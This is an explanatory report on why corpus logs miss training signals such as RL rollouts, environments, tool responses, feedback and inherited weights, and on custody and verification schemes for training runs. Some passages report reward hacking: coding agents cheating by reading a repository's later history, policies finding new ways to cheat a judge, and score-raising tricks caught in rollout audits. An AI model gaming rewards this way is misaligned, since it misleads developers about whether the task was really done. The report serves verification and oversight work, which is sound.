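# Training signals that never pass through a static corpus

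## What a corpus log records and which training signals it misses

Training a large language model sets its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. The developer, the organisation that trains the model and makes claims about it, usually begins with a static corpus, a body of text that is complete before training starts and does not depend on the model being trained. A careful developer also keeps a corpus log, which records the files in the corpus, how the developer filtered them and the order in which training used them. A regulator or customer who wants to know what went into a model would naturally ask for this log first.

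Suppose a small company releases a model for legal research and publishes a corpus log that accurately lists all 40 million documents. The company started from another developer's model and trained it further on these documents. It then trained the model on simulated legal tasks, where the model could search the web and a second model graded its answers. The downloaded model, the tasks, the grades and the search results all affected the final weights, but none of them appear in the log.

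Few real developers could produce even this log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the provenance of most pretraining corpora as thinly documented, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) reports that major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons. The example assumes the company has a perfect log to show what would still be missing if every developer kept one.

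### The update rule

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the developer's software takes the current weights and a batch of training material, measures with a loss function how badly the model did on that batch, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest case:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; dₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, dₜ for the batch, L for the loss function, ∇L for its gradient (how the loss changes as each weight changes), and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the shift. Practical methods also carry a memory of earlier gradients, the optimizer state sₜ. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, therefore write a step as a function f of weights, optimizer state and batch. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training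 Data*, write out two further inputs: the settings M, which include the loss function and the random seeds, and a term c for the small random errors of the hardware. Together these give

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ; M, c)

Applying the update rule from the first step to the last eliminates the intermediate weights, so the final weights depend only on the starting weights θ₀, the starting optimizer state s₀, the whole sequence of batches, the settings and the noise. A training signal is anything that causally affects the final weights, and it must enter through one of these terms.

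A corpus log records only the batches that the developer drew from the corpus. It does not record the starting weights, which may be random numbers generated from a seed or somebody else's finished model. The rest of the record can be worthless without this information. Choi and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could declare that training began at the final weights, in which case almost any list of documents would be consistent with the result. Liu and Sharma therefore require whoever checks a run to have the full starting state before the check begins.

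A corpus log also doesn't show the training settings. Training on a page of abusive text with the ordinary loss function teaches a model to write such pages, but reversing the sign of the loss teaches it to avoid them. The corpus log would be identical in both cases.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the longest stage for most models, the model reads text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when it gave the actual one a low probability. The text therefore supplies both the input and the correct answers. Models that have only gone through this stage complete text and do not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and they reproduce the patterns of their corpus indiscriminately. A developer could list the entire input to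 pretraining before the run begins.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on pairs of a prompt and a good response. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, while present systems often use millions of examples, some of them synthetic. A corpus log can record these pairs as another set of files. For the synthetic pairs, it would need an extra field to show that another model wrote them.

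Reinforcement learning replaces the answer key with a score. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over what to write or do next. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, with everything it wrote, every tool it called and what came back. The environment is the program that sets the task, responds to the policy's actions and ends the attempt. The reward function is the code, model or person that turns a rollout into a score. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to raise as

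J(θ) = E[ r(o) ], with q drawn from D and o drawn from π_θ(· | q)

The policy π_θ generates an output o for each question q drawn from a set D, the reward function r scores the output, and the objective is the average score. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict human preferences, or from a rule that compares the output with a reference answer.

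In reinforcement learning, the batch dₜ depends on the weights θₜ, as well as on the question, the environment, the reward function and some random draws, whereas in pretraining it is an independent input to the update rule. If the weights at step 500 had been slightly different, the policy would have generated different text, and step 501 would have trained on that text instead. A corpus log can record the questions in D, but they are a small part of what the model learned from.

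Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise the field around this difference in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of what developers do after pretraining. They call learning off-policy when the trajectories come from outside the current model, and on-policy when the current model generates them. This distinction does not quite match the one between static corpora and other training signals, because they count replayed rollouts from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy, even though those rollouts did not exist before training and depend on the model being trained.

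*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training with human feedback as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly revise preference data, reward models and safety policies. A corpus log that closes at the end of pretraining does not record any of those revisions.

### Custody of data in five steps

A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record of a thing's origin, handling and use. It needs a second party, the verifier, to check the developer's claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs. It calls the developer the Prover and the second party the Verifier, and assumes that the Prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant.

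1. Hash. The developer runs each file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short string. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
2. Commit. The developer hands the strings to the verifier before training. The verifier cannot read the files from them, but the developer can no longer swap a file unnoticed.
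3. Train. The developer runs the training and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals.
4. Disclose. When the verifier asks, the developer produces the files and checkpoints, if necessary only inside a sealed computer cluster that both parties trust.
5. Check. The verifier hashes the files again, compares the strings, and repeats some sampled stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved checkpoint to the next.

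Matching hashes alone would show that the files are the promised ones, but not that the model was trained on them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in audits generally, a developer can have a harmless dataset inspected and train on another. Repeating stretches of training closes part of that gap. The verifier starts from a checkpoint W₁, runs the declared batches, and accepts if the result is within a small distance ε of the next checkpoint W₂. The tolerance is needed because hardware noise makes results differ even between runs with the same starting checkpoint and batches.

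The developer must keep more than a corpus log to allow such a check. Shavit calls the required record the training transcript and defines it as T = {M, D, W}. M is the information needed to reproduce the run, including the settings, the random seed and the loss function. D is the training data as an ordered sequence of batches, and W is the intermediate checkpoints. A corpus log corresponds to D, or to the share of D that came from files.

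Shavit also wants every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each initialized with the final weights of the one before. The legal-research company in the example would fail this requirement with no dishonest intent, because it started from downloaded weights.

Engineers have started to build parts of such a record into ordinary software. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists claims that a training system can record and sign: the identity and version of datasets, the code, the software environment, the settings and seeds, the type of hardware, and the times and outputs of the run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that produces such records automatically, using a framework that signs each step of a process. These records cover much more of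 M than a corpus log does. They are weaker on starting weights, which Tan and colleagues treat as third-party artifacts whose provenance is often incomplete or unverifiable.

A signature ties a claim to a file but doesn't make the claim true. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys stronger methods for checking the computation, namely cryptographic proofs that a developer ran each update step on the data and weights it had committed to. These proofs don't verify the committed inputs themselves, so a batch of rollouts that the developer had doctored beforehand would pass.

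### What makes a corpus loggable

The five steps suit a corpus because of four properties that are easy to take for granted.

A corpus exists before training, so the developer can commit to all of it in advance. Shavit explains that this timing helps the verifier because the developer does not yet know which weights will result and cannot tailor a false dataset to fit them.

A static corpus does not depend on the model being trained. A verifier can study the files alone, and the same files could train any other model.

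A static corpus is a finite list of items, so the developer can hash every item and the verifier can search the whole list for anything that should not be there.

A document in a corpus enters training as text to be predicted, so a person who reads it knows roughly what the model was learning to produce, even though the document's exact effect on the weights may be hard to determine.

Each of the five signals outside the corpus breaks at least two of these properties.

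| Signal | Exists before training | Does not depend on the model | Finite list of items | Enters as text to be predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model generates | Broken | Broken | Holds once the run has ended | Broken in reinforcement learning, where a score decides whether the text becomes more or less likely |
| Environments | Holds for the program, broken for the rollouts | Holds for the program, broken for the rollouts | Broken where the program can set tasks without end | Broken: the program shapes rollouts and is not itself a target |
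| Live tools and web pages | Broken: the response arrives during the run | Broken: the policy chooses the query | Holds once the run has ended | Usually broken: the policy reads the response as context |
| Human and AI feedback | Holds if the developer collected it in advance | Usually broken: raters compare answers from the model or an earlier version of it | Holds for a set of rankings, broken for a grading model that can score any text | Broken: it enters as a ranking or a score |
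| Inherited weights | Holds | Holds | Broken: one block of numbers with no separate items to inspect | Broken: they enter as θ₀ |

The feedback row is mixed because developers collect feedback in different ways. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline form, in which the developer uses preference data it already has, from an online form, in which it gathers more during training. The offline form produces a file that a developer can hash and commit to like any other, though the answers in it may come from an earlier fine-tuned version of the model.

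A corpus log would still mislead even if the developer added every rollout and web page from training, because a reader could not tell which texts the training had encouraged, which it had discouraged and which the policy had only read. The log also has to include the scores and the reward function alongside the text.

### "Not logged" and "cannot be logged"

A signal may be missing from a log because it passed through the developer's computers and nobody kept a copy, or because no record within the developer's power would contain it. People arguing about custody often confuse these two cases. Most of the signals in the table belong, at least in part, to the first.

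Under the update rule, a rollout and its score can change the weights only by entering f as part of a batch. Liu and Sharma rely on the two main training frameworks compiling each update into a closed program with no hidden inputs, which a checker can extract and replay. Whatever changed the weights at a step was therefore in the computer's memory at that step, and the developer could have saved or hashed it. Liu and Sharma tested their system only on pretraining, with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Its use for reinforcement learning is still an inference from the design, but a reasonable one, since they describe the method as general over any closed update function.

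A developer cannot commit to rollouts before training, because they do not yet exist. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend advance commitment to online reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their proof-of-training-data protocol for the same reason. A developer can still hash each batch when it is used, but without the protection that came from committing blind.

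The second kind of gap concerns how the data was produced. The company in the example could have saved an exact copy of every page its model retrieved, but it could not have recorded why the search engine returned those pages, and the same query a month later might return others. It could have recorded the file of downloaded weights and its hash, but not the documents the original developer trained them on, unless that developer shared its own log. Similarly, a log can record a human rater's click but not the reasoning behind it.

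Re-running the computation does not help with signals of this sort, so the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study a related problem for the outputs of AI systems, where a computation consults an outside source such as a human judge, a physical experiment or the web. They show that no method can prove all such computations correct while keeping the underlying data secret, but that such proofs become possible for all of them if the outside source signs each answer. Their result does not concern training, but by analogy, a signed web page or rating would let a verifier confirm who supplied it. The signature would not show that the page was accurate or that nobody had planted it.

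A corpus log also misses any signal that the developer could have logged but chose to leave out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that the computing a developer declared was as described and checking that there was no undeclared computing. A corpus log, a training transcript and a signed list of rollouts all help with the first task. For the second, the verifier needs a record that the developer does not write, such as the sealed capture of all traffic in and out of a data center that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

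## Text a model writes and then learns from

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the text that it then trains on. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a freely available model with 1.7 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems. Their run took 1,000 steps, each with the same five parts.

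1. Draw. The training software draws 256 problems from a fixed collection of about 53,000.
2. Sample. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem, which makes 4,096 rollouts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 answers differ.
3. Score. A checking program gives each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0.
4. Update. The software uses the answers and scores to work out a small change to the weights, and applies it.
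5. Discard. The next step samples new answers with the new weights. Developers typically delete the old ones.

### How a score moves the weights

In part 4, each problem x contributes the following to the change in the weights:

g(x) = w(x) · E[ (r(x, y) − p(x)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

Each answer y that the policy writes to a problem gets a score r, and the baseline p is the policy's average score on that problem. The training update multiplies r − p by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. It then averages these products over the answers and multiplies the result by w, which sets how much the problem counts.

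If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so the update makes each correct answer more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the baseline and the policy learns nothing from that problem at that step.

Common algorithms differ in the factor w. REINFORCE, the oldest, sets it to 1. GRPO, a popular method for reasoning models, uses 1/√(p(1 − p)), and MaxRL, which Sheng and colleagues used for their main runs, uses 1/p. For the problem above, w is 1, about 2.3 and 4, respectively. The same rollouts with the same scores would therefore change the model's weights by different amounts, so a record of the rollouts has to include the algorithm as well.

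The baseline also makes a rollout's effect on the weights hard to determine from that rollout alone. A correct answer is strongly reinforced when the other 15 answers in its group failed and barely reinforced when they succeeded, so the record must include the whole group. It must also show which groups the software left out of the update. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the software drops an entire group if the reward for any rollout in it is unknown. A log of everything the policy wrote would include those groups, even though they never affected the weights.

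The same system runs some rollouts that influence training without entering a batch. It trains a model and also revises the harness, the software that surrounds the model and supplies its instructions and tools. To decide whether to adopt a new harness, it runs 184 rollouts with each version on the same 46 tasks, compares the results, and discards all 368. The decision affects every later rollout. A complete record of the batches would include those later rollouts but not the 368 used to make the decision.

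### Synthetic data that a developer stores first

Some machine-written training text is produced outside such a loop. A developer can ask a model for a hundred thousand questions and answers, filter them, save the file and train on it a month later. If a model other than the one being trained wrote the text, the file is a static corpus like any other and can be added to the corpus log.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing such files. Every sample carries an append-only chain of records that gives the name and version of each processing step, the time and a hash of the settings. Samples that fail a quality check go into a separate file with the reason for the rejection. Each run ends with a manifest and a checksum for every output file, and the developer could give those checksums to a verifier as a commitment before training.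 The library can also call models from more than a hundred outside providers, so the record may name a generator that the developer never had a copy of and can't run again.

Rollouts can also become a stored file. *ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026) used old rollouts from finished training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model to train the final checkpoint further. The team kept rollouts that reached a correct result, had a second model mark the passages worth imitating, and applied the loss only to those passages. On rollouts from a run in which several teacher models guided the policy, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.4% to 62.2%, while training on the same rollouts without the markings gave 58.5%. A log that listed only the files would not distinguish these two results. The developer could commit to this file before the extra training began, but the text still came from an earlier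 state of the model it trains.

### Self-play, where the model also writes the questions

Sheng and colleagues used a fixed collection of problems, the only part of the loop that a corpus log covered. In self-play the model also writes the problems, so the log covers none of the loop.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The solver then sees two of these three pieces and has to work out the missing output, input, or program. The interpreter checks the answer, and the solver earns 1 if it is right and 0 if not, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses.

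The proposer earns its reward for questions that are hard but possible. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward is

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A question that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts earns a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The reward therefore depends on the policy's current ability, and the same question might earn nothing a few hundred steps later. The prompt for each new question includes a few earlier ones from a growing memory, so an early question can influence many later ones even if the model never trains on it again.

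This training raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter base model and 15.2 points for a version specialized in code, although every training question was about programs. With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same method occasionally produced reasoning that its designers found alarming. This stage used no outside data, so the cause might lie in the questions the model wrote for itself or in its starting weights, since all these models had already been pretrained on human text.

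*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) also does without a pretrained model, starting both a generator and a learner from random weights. The generator writes small programs in a minimal programming language, and a simulated machine runs them to produce strings of bytes. The learner trains on those strings with the ordinary next-token loss. The generator earns a reward when a string would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have already been moving, a sign that the string contains structure the learner can pick up. The team first tried rewarding strings that were hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes.

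The learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music as the computing budget grew, without training on any of them. The paper describes this as an initial proof of concept, and a model that predicts bytes is far from a useful assistant. A developer could still truthfully submit an empty corpus log for the run.

An empty log would omit the natural data that influenced the final weights. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by testing the learner on a collection of web text and on DNA sequences, though no gradient came from that data. The log would also omit the learner's earlier weights. The reward compares the current weights with those from halfway back through the run, so anyone recomputing a reward would need that older checkpoint. The machine's output is easy to record, though, because the same program and random input always produce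 the same bytes. The developer could save the programs and random inputs and regenerate the output.

A method labeled "data-free" may still read outside documents. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a method in which one policy writes tasks from documents and another answers them by searching for information. A frozen copy of the starting model writes the marking criteria from the same documents and grades the answers. The method uses no human-written prompts and raised scores on open-ended tasks by up to 10.4 points, but the documents are outside material and should be logged. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) distinguishes systems that generate their own tasks, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Agent0, from systems that rely on labeled examples or documents, such as R-Few and SPICE. Agent0 also has no outside check on its answers, because it treats the model's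 most frequent answer as correct. *SPADE* (2026) lists another method without outside data, Language Self-Play, from 2025.

### Rebuilding a trained model from its rollouts

Developers delete rollouts because they assume the weights have already absorbed anything useful in them. Sheng and colleagues tested how much a model can still learn from the text. They saved every batch from their runs in order, then tried to train a fresh copy of the starting model to the level those runs had reached, using only the archive.

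They first repeated the original updates with the same rollouts, rewards and settings. In exact arithmetic this would reproduce the run, but the copy improved briefly and then collapsed. By step 100, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was near zero. A standard correction for the mismatch between the copy and the original policy delayed the collapse until roughly step 600.

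The baseline explains the collapse. Write π for the policy that wrote the rollouts, π⁺ for the same policy restricted to its correct answers, and π̂ for the copy. For one problem, repeating the update raises the quantity

w · p · [ −KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero when they are the same. The first term pulls the copy toward the correct answers. The second term, which comes from the baseline, pushes the copy away from the policy that generated the rollouts. This push is zero as long as the copy matches the original. A rounding difference between them makes it nonzero, and each further step can then enlarge the gap.

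Their second method, maximum likelihood replay, ignores the rewards. It goes through the saved batches in order, making one update per batch, and trains the copy to predict every answer, right or wrong, with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. This loss shrinks the distance KL(π ‖ π̂), which the baseline had been enlarging, so it corrects small errors instead of amplifying them.

A model can improve by imitating a policy's wrong answers along with its right ones. The copy learns nothing from the first batch, because the starting model wrote it. By the second batch, rewards have made the policy very slightly better, so the batch contains slightly more correct answers. Imitating the whole batch brings the copy to about the level of the policy that wrote it, one step behind the current policy.

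Over the 1,000 steps, the copy's scores on four benchmarks stayed close to those of the original run, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Batch order mattered a great deal. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the archive backward, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within the first 100 updates, close to the original run's final score. It then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earliest and weakest rollouts. Replay in random order ended between the forward and backward results.

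The early rise in the backward run suggests that the last batches provide most of the benefit. Sheng and colleagues tested this by training the starting model repeatedly on those batches alone. The table gives the remaining gap to the fully trained model in percentage points, averaged over tests that allow between 1 and 32 attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Starting model | Last batches only | Full archive |
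|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.7 (1 batch) | 0.4 |
| 1.7 billion weights, AIME 2025 competition problems | 4.2 | 0.8 (1 batch) | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion weights, Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 71.9 | 0.9 (1 batch) | 0.3 |
| 360 million weights, GSM8K school mathematics | 22.6 | 0.9 (50 batches) | 0.3 |

On the logic puzzles, where the starting model had almost no skill, training on one batch out of a thousand recovered nearly all of the improvement. Sheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on finding a better way of answering, and that learning it afterward from examples takes little compute.

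Replaying only the last batch does not always match full training. For the 360-million-weight model, it left a gap of 5.2 points. Closing that gap took 50 batches, which contain about 1.6 million rollouts because that run sampled 128 answers per problem. In a maze task, the fully trained model solved 25.2% of mazes at the first attempt, compared with 15.7% after replay of the last step and 24.7% after replay of the last ten steps.

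The language models in these experiments had at most 4 billion weights, and each task was a single question with one answer that a program could check. Nobody has shown the same recovery for a large model that works for hours with tools. ROSS found useful material in a coding agent's rollouts, and retraining raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 64.2% to 68.4%. But that experiment started from the finished model, so it does not show that the rollouts could have rebuilt it. Sheng and colleagues also compared mostly scores, and two models with equal scores can have different weights and behave differently on other tasks.

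### The archive as something to protect

Even with these limits, a small file of rollouts can carry much of what a training run achieved. If each rollout has 2,000 tokens, the last batch of the mathematics run contains about 8.2 million tokens, which take up 33 megabytes at 4 bytes each. The model's weights, at 2 bytes each, take up 3.4 gigabytes, about a hundred times as much. Someone who copied the small file and downloaded the public starting model could recover most of the benefit of the run.

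The rollouts might not even need to come from the same starting model. Sheng and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 600 million weights, on a larger model's rollouts. On two mathematics benchmarks, its results came close to those of a model trained on fresh answers from the fully trained teacher, even when the small model saw only the last batch of rollouts. Training on that batch alone worked less well on harder competition problems.

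The archive therefore needs its own chain of custody. If a developer guards its weights but leaves rollouts on a shared drive, anyone who can read the drive has a usable copy of the skill. Showing the rollouts to a verifier carries the same risk, which is a reason to hand over hashes first and open the files only inside the kind of sealed cluster that Shavit proposes. A second developer that obtained the rollouts could also enter them in its own corpus log as ordinary text, and nothing in the answers would show that they came from someone else's training run.

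Rebuilding a model by replay also takes less information than verifying the original run, because replay needs only the prompts and answers in order. A verifier needs the scores, groups, settings and checkpoints, and still has to establish separately that the declared policy wrote the answers.

### How much space a full record would take

Keeping every rollout from the mathematics run would take about 33 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The run's 1,000 steps of 4,096 rollouts, at 2,000 tokens each, come to about 8.2 billion tokens, and each token takes 4 bytes.

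The assumed length is long compared with published measurements from small runs. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) measured 975,464 tokens per step for a 4-billion-parameter model under a standard method, about an eighth of the 8.2 million assumed here. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counted between 11 million and 88 million training tokens in its standard runs with another model of that size. Those tokens would take up between 43 and 350 megabytes.

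A very large developer might have a run that produces 10¹⁴ tokens, an invented figure about twelve thousand times that of the mathematics run. The text would fill 400 terabytes, or twenty 20-terabyte hard drives. Saving the probability of every sampled token at the same precision would double that. Both amounts are small for an organization that can afford to generate so much text.

Saving a checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-weight model after each of the 1,000 steps would take 3.4 terabytes, a hundred times as much space as the rollouts. A developer short of storage would do better to save fewer checkpoints and keep all the rollouts.

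### What developers keep today

In practice, engineers don't follow this arithmetic, partly because they keep rollouts for a different purpose. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook that draws on runs with one or a few processors, Verma (2026) recommends logging every rollout on its own line, with the step number, the full answer, the tool calls, every component of the reward, and the version of the reward code. If training produces too many rollouts to log, Verma accepts logging only a sample of them and reserves full logging for evaluations.

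Verma wants to catch the policy raising its score without doing the task, and reading a sample of rollouts works well for this. A trick that earns reward becomes common in the rollouts, so someone who reads a few hundred will probably see it.

A sampled log is much weaker evidence of what went into a model than a full log. If a developer logs 1% of rollouts at random and ten harmful ones enter the training batches, the chance that none of the ten appears in the log is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the developer chooses the sample, the verifier learns even less. Sampling also breaks up the groups, so nobody can recompute the baseline or the update. Verma's suggested format stores a digest of what the tools returned instead of the full response, which keeps the log small but prevents anyone from reconstructing what the policy read.

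Larger projects inspect more sessions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers training in 147 environments, reports auditing between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. The auditors extracted the tool results, errors and rewards from each session and confirmed every suspicion against the raw event logs. *SearchArt* (2026) describes an automated system that inspects rollouts and adds newly discovered tricks to a written set of audit rules after each experiment. These checks need the raw text for days or weeks, but a verifier might ask for it years after the model's release.

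A developer could hash every rollout before deleting it. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 4 million rollouts of the mathematics run would take up about 131 megabytes. But once the text is gone, no one can use the hashes to read it, score it again or search it for something harmful.

The last few batches were enough to rebuild the benchmark scores, but they may not be enough to trace a habit the model picked up earlier. A habit from step 200 could survive in the final weights without showing in any of the last answers to mathematics problems. To find its source, a verifier would need the batches from around step 200, which developers might be tempted to discard because of the recovery results.

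## Reinforcement-learning environments and reward functions

An archive of rollouts contains what the policy wrote and how each attempt scored, but not the programs that set the tasks and calculated the scores. Those programs mostly determine which behaviour training strengthens. Many developers download them or buy them from other companies, so their origin needs to be recorded as much as a document's does.

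### One software-repair task, part by part

Software repair is one of the most common tasks in reinforcement-learning environments. *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines a repair task by a repository (the program's files), a base commit (the version of those files saved before the repair), a problem statement (such as a user's bug report), and a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly). The policy submits a patch, a list of edits to the files. The reward is 1 if the patched program passes all the required tests and 0 otherwise.

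Suppose a calendar library wrongly rejects the date 29 February 2000, and a user reports the bug. The policy receives the report and a working copy of the library. It lists the files, opens the one that handles leap years, changes a line, runs the library's own tests and submits the patch. A separate program then applies the patch to a fresh copy and runs tests that the policy never saw. One checks that the library now accepts 29 February 2000, and others check that it still rejects 29 February 1900.

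| Part | In the example | What a record can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's bug report | Text that the developer can list and a person can read |
| Starting files | The library and the system it runs on | Files that the developer can hash, usually too many to read |
| Tools | A command line and an editor | Code that the developer can hash, though each response exists only when the tool runs |
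| State changes | The edited line and any files the tests create | Behaviour that exists only during the rollout |
| Hidden tests | The checks on the two dates | Code that the developer can hash and a person can read |
| Score | 1 or 0 | A result that exists only after the tests run |

Developers usually pack the files, tools and often the tests into a container image, a bundle that behaves much the same on any computer. *SWE-Master* (2026), another project on coding agents, prepared its tests in advance and loaded them into about 13,000 images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), which describes training a model with 501 billion weights, identifies the images for its office-work tasks by digest, a hash of their contents.

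Files left in a task's container image can change what the task teaches, even if its instructions and tests stay the same. A code repository often contains its own later history, including the real repair. A researcher told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, that a model can cheat by opening those later versions. The model is then rewarded for finding the answer instead of repairing the code. Reflection removed this history from its images and graded each patch in a separate container.

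The score in a large run depends on more than the tests. In the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a judge model checked passing patches for cheating, and flagged patches received no credit for correctness. A length penalty lowered the reward for long answers. Reflection updated the judge's written criteria during the four-week run as the policy learned new ways to cheat, so the same patch could have earned credit one week and none the next.

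Different versions of even a simple answer-checker can grade the same answer differently. The mathematics checker that Reflection started from did not properly handle square roots written as sqrt(13) rather than in standard mathematical notation. After Reflection's engineers fixed this, the checker marked some answers right that it had previously marked wrong, though the questions had not changed.

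Other parts of a task are set only when it runs. For programming contests, Reflection's software chose at random whether the policy had to write Python or C++. In tasks with many tools, it was equally likely to show the policy full descriptions of all the tools or a short menu for looking them up. A log of the container image would not show which version of the task the policy received.

*SWE-World* replaces the container with two trained models. One predicts what each command would return, and the other predicts the test results. A developer could hash both models' weights, but nobody could read the tools or tests from them.

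### What a hash of an environment leaves unlisted

A matching hash doesn't show what tasks an environment can set or what a policy will learn from them.

With a fixed task list, the developer can at least hash each task and let the verifier read them. Reflection's final list held nearly one million tasks, which would take one person more than eight years to read at one minute per task and 2,000 hours a year. Reflection also removed tasks after seeing the policy exploit them. A fixed list can therefore lose its independence from the model being trained, which is one of the properties that make a corpus easy to log.

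A procedural generator is a program that turns a seed, usually a single number, into a task. A program that draws mazes might be only fifty lines long, yet with 64-bit seeds it can accept about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different inputs. Looking at them all, at one maze a second, would take about 585 billion years. If the code contains an instruction that produces something different for one seed in a billion, someone reading the fifty lines would find it, but someone reading a sample of the tasks would probably see only the usual ones.

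The developer can still record every task the policy met. A run that draws 256 tasks at each of 1,000 steps uses 256,000 seeds, which take up about 2 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Anyone with the same generator could then recreate the tasks from the seeds. This is much less reliable when a language model writes the tasks, so it is more practical to save the tasks themselves. Reflection, for example, had a model write university mathematics questions by combining concepts from an inventory of several thousand. An inventory of 3,000 concepts would allow 4.5 billion combinations of three, and the model could write many questions about each.

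A simulator imitates a physical or commercial system, such as a pole balancing on a moving cart, a holiday-rental website or a spreadsheet program, and responds to the policy's actions. Barber and Denain found that one simulated application may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds just one. Even a single task can lead to an enormous number of situations. In Reflection's tool-use environments, a task offered about 62 tools on average, and conversations with a simulated user averaged about 30 tool calls. Choosing one of 62 tools 30 times allows more than 10⁵³ sequences, not counting the different inputs to each tool.

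Training on the same simulator can also produce different behaviour from one run to the next. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu Hung Ming (2026) trained eight networks on each of two toy simulators, one of them the cart and pole, changing only the random seed between runs on the same simulator. Rules extracted from the networks' logs overlapped considerably, but in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. These networks are tiny compared with a language model.

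Training can also affect skills that no listed task covers. Reflection used no web-search tasks in the first 83% of its run. Its model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, still rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. Reflection takes this as evidence that skills transferred from other subjects, but one run is not enough to tell which tasks produced the gain. A verifier who checked the task list for that period would have found no web-search tasks.

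### Who builds environments and who sells them

Published counts of environments are hard to compare because some engineers call a container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection of containers and tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments, which the developers built from real software problems in thousands of repositories and nine programming languages. *Avalon-M1* reports 147 environments, and Reflection reports nearly one million tasks. A custody record therefore needs a count of tasks as well as environments.

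Reflection began with several million tasks from open collections, outside suppliers and its own software, then kept the hardest and most reliable. In describing the repair tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* names the seven open collections used but not the commercial vendors. Open collections helped early in development but needed heavy filtering, and Reflection rejected the open terminal tasks it examined because their quality was too low. The tasks it bought were good but expensive.

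Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at between $200 and $2,000 per task. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Some interviewees sell environments, and nearly all the figures are anonymous, so these figures are better evidence of the rough scale of prices than of typical prices.

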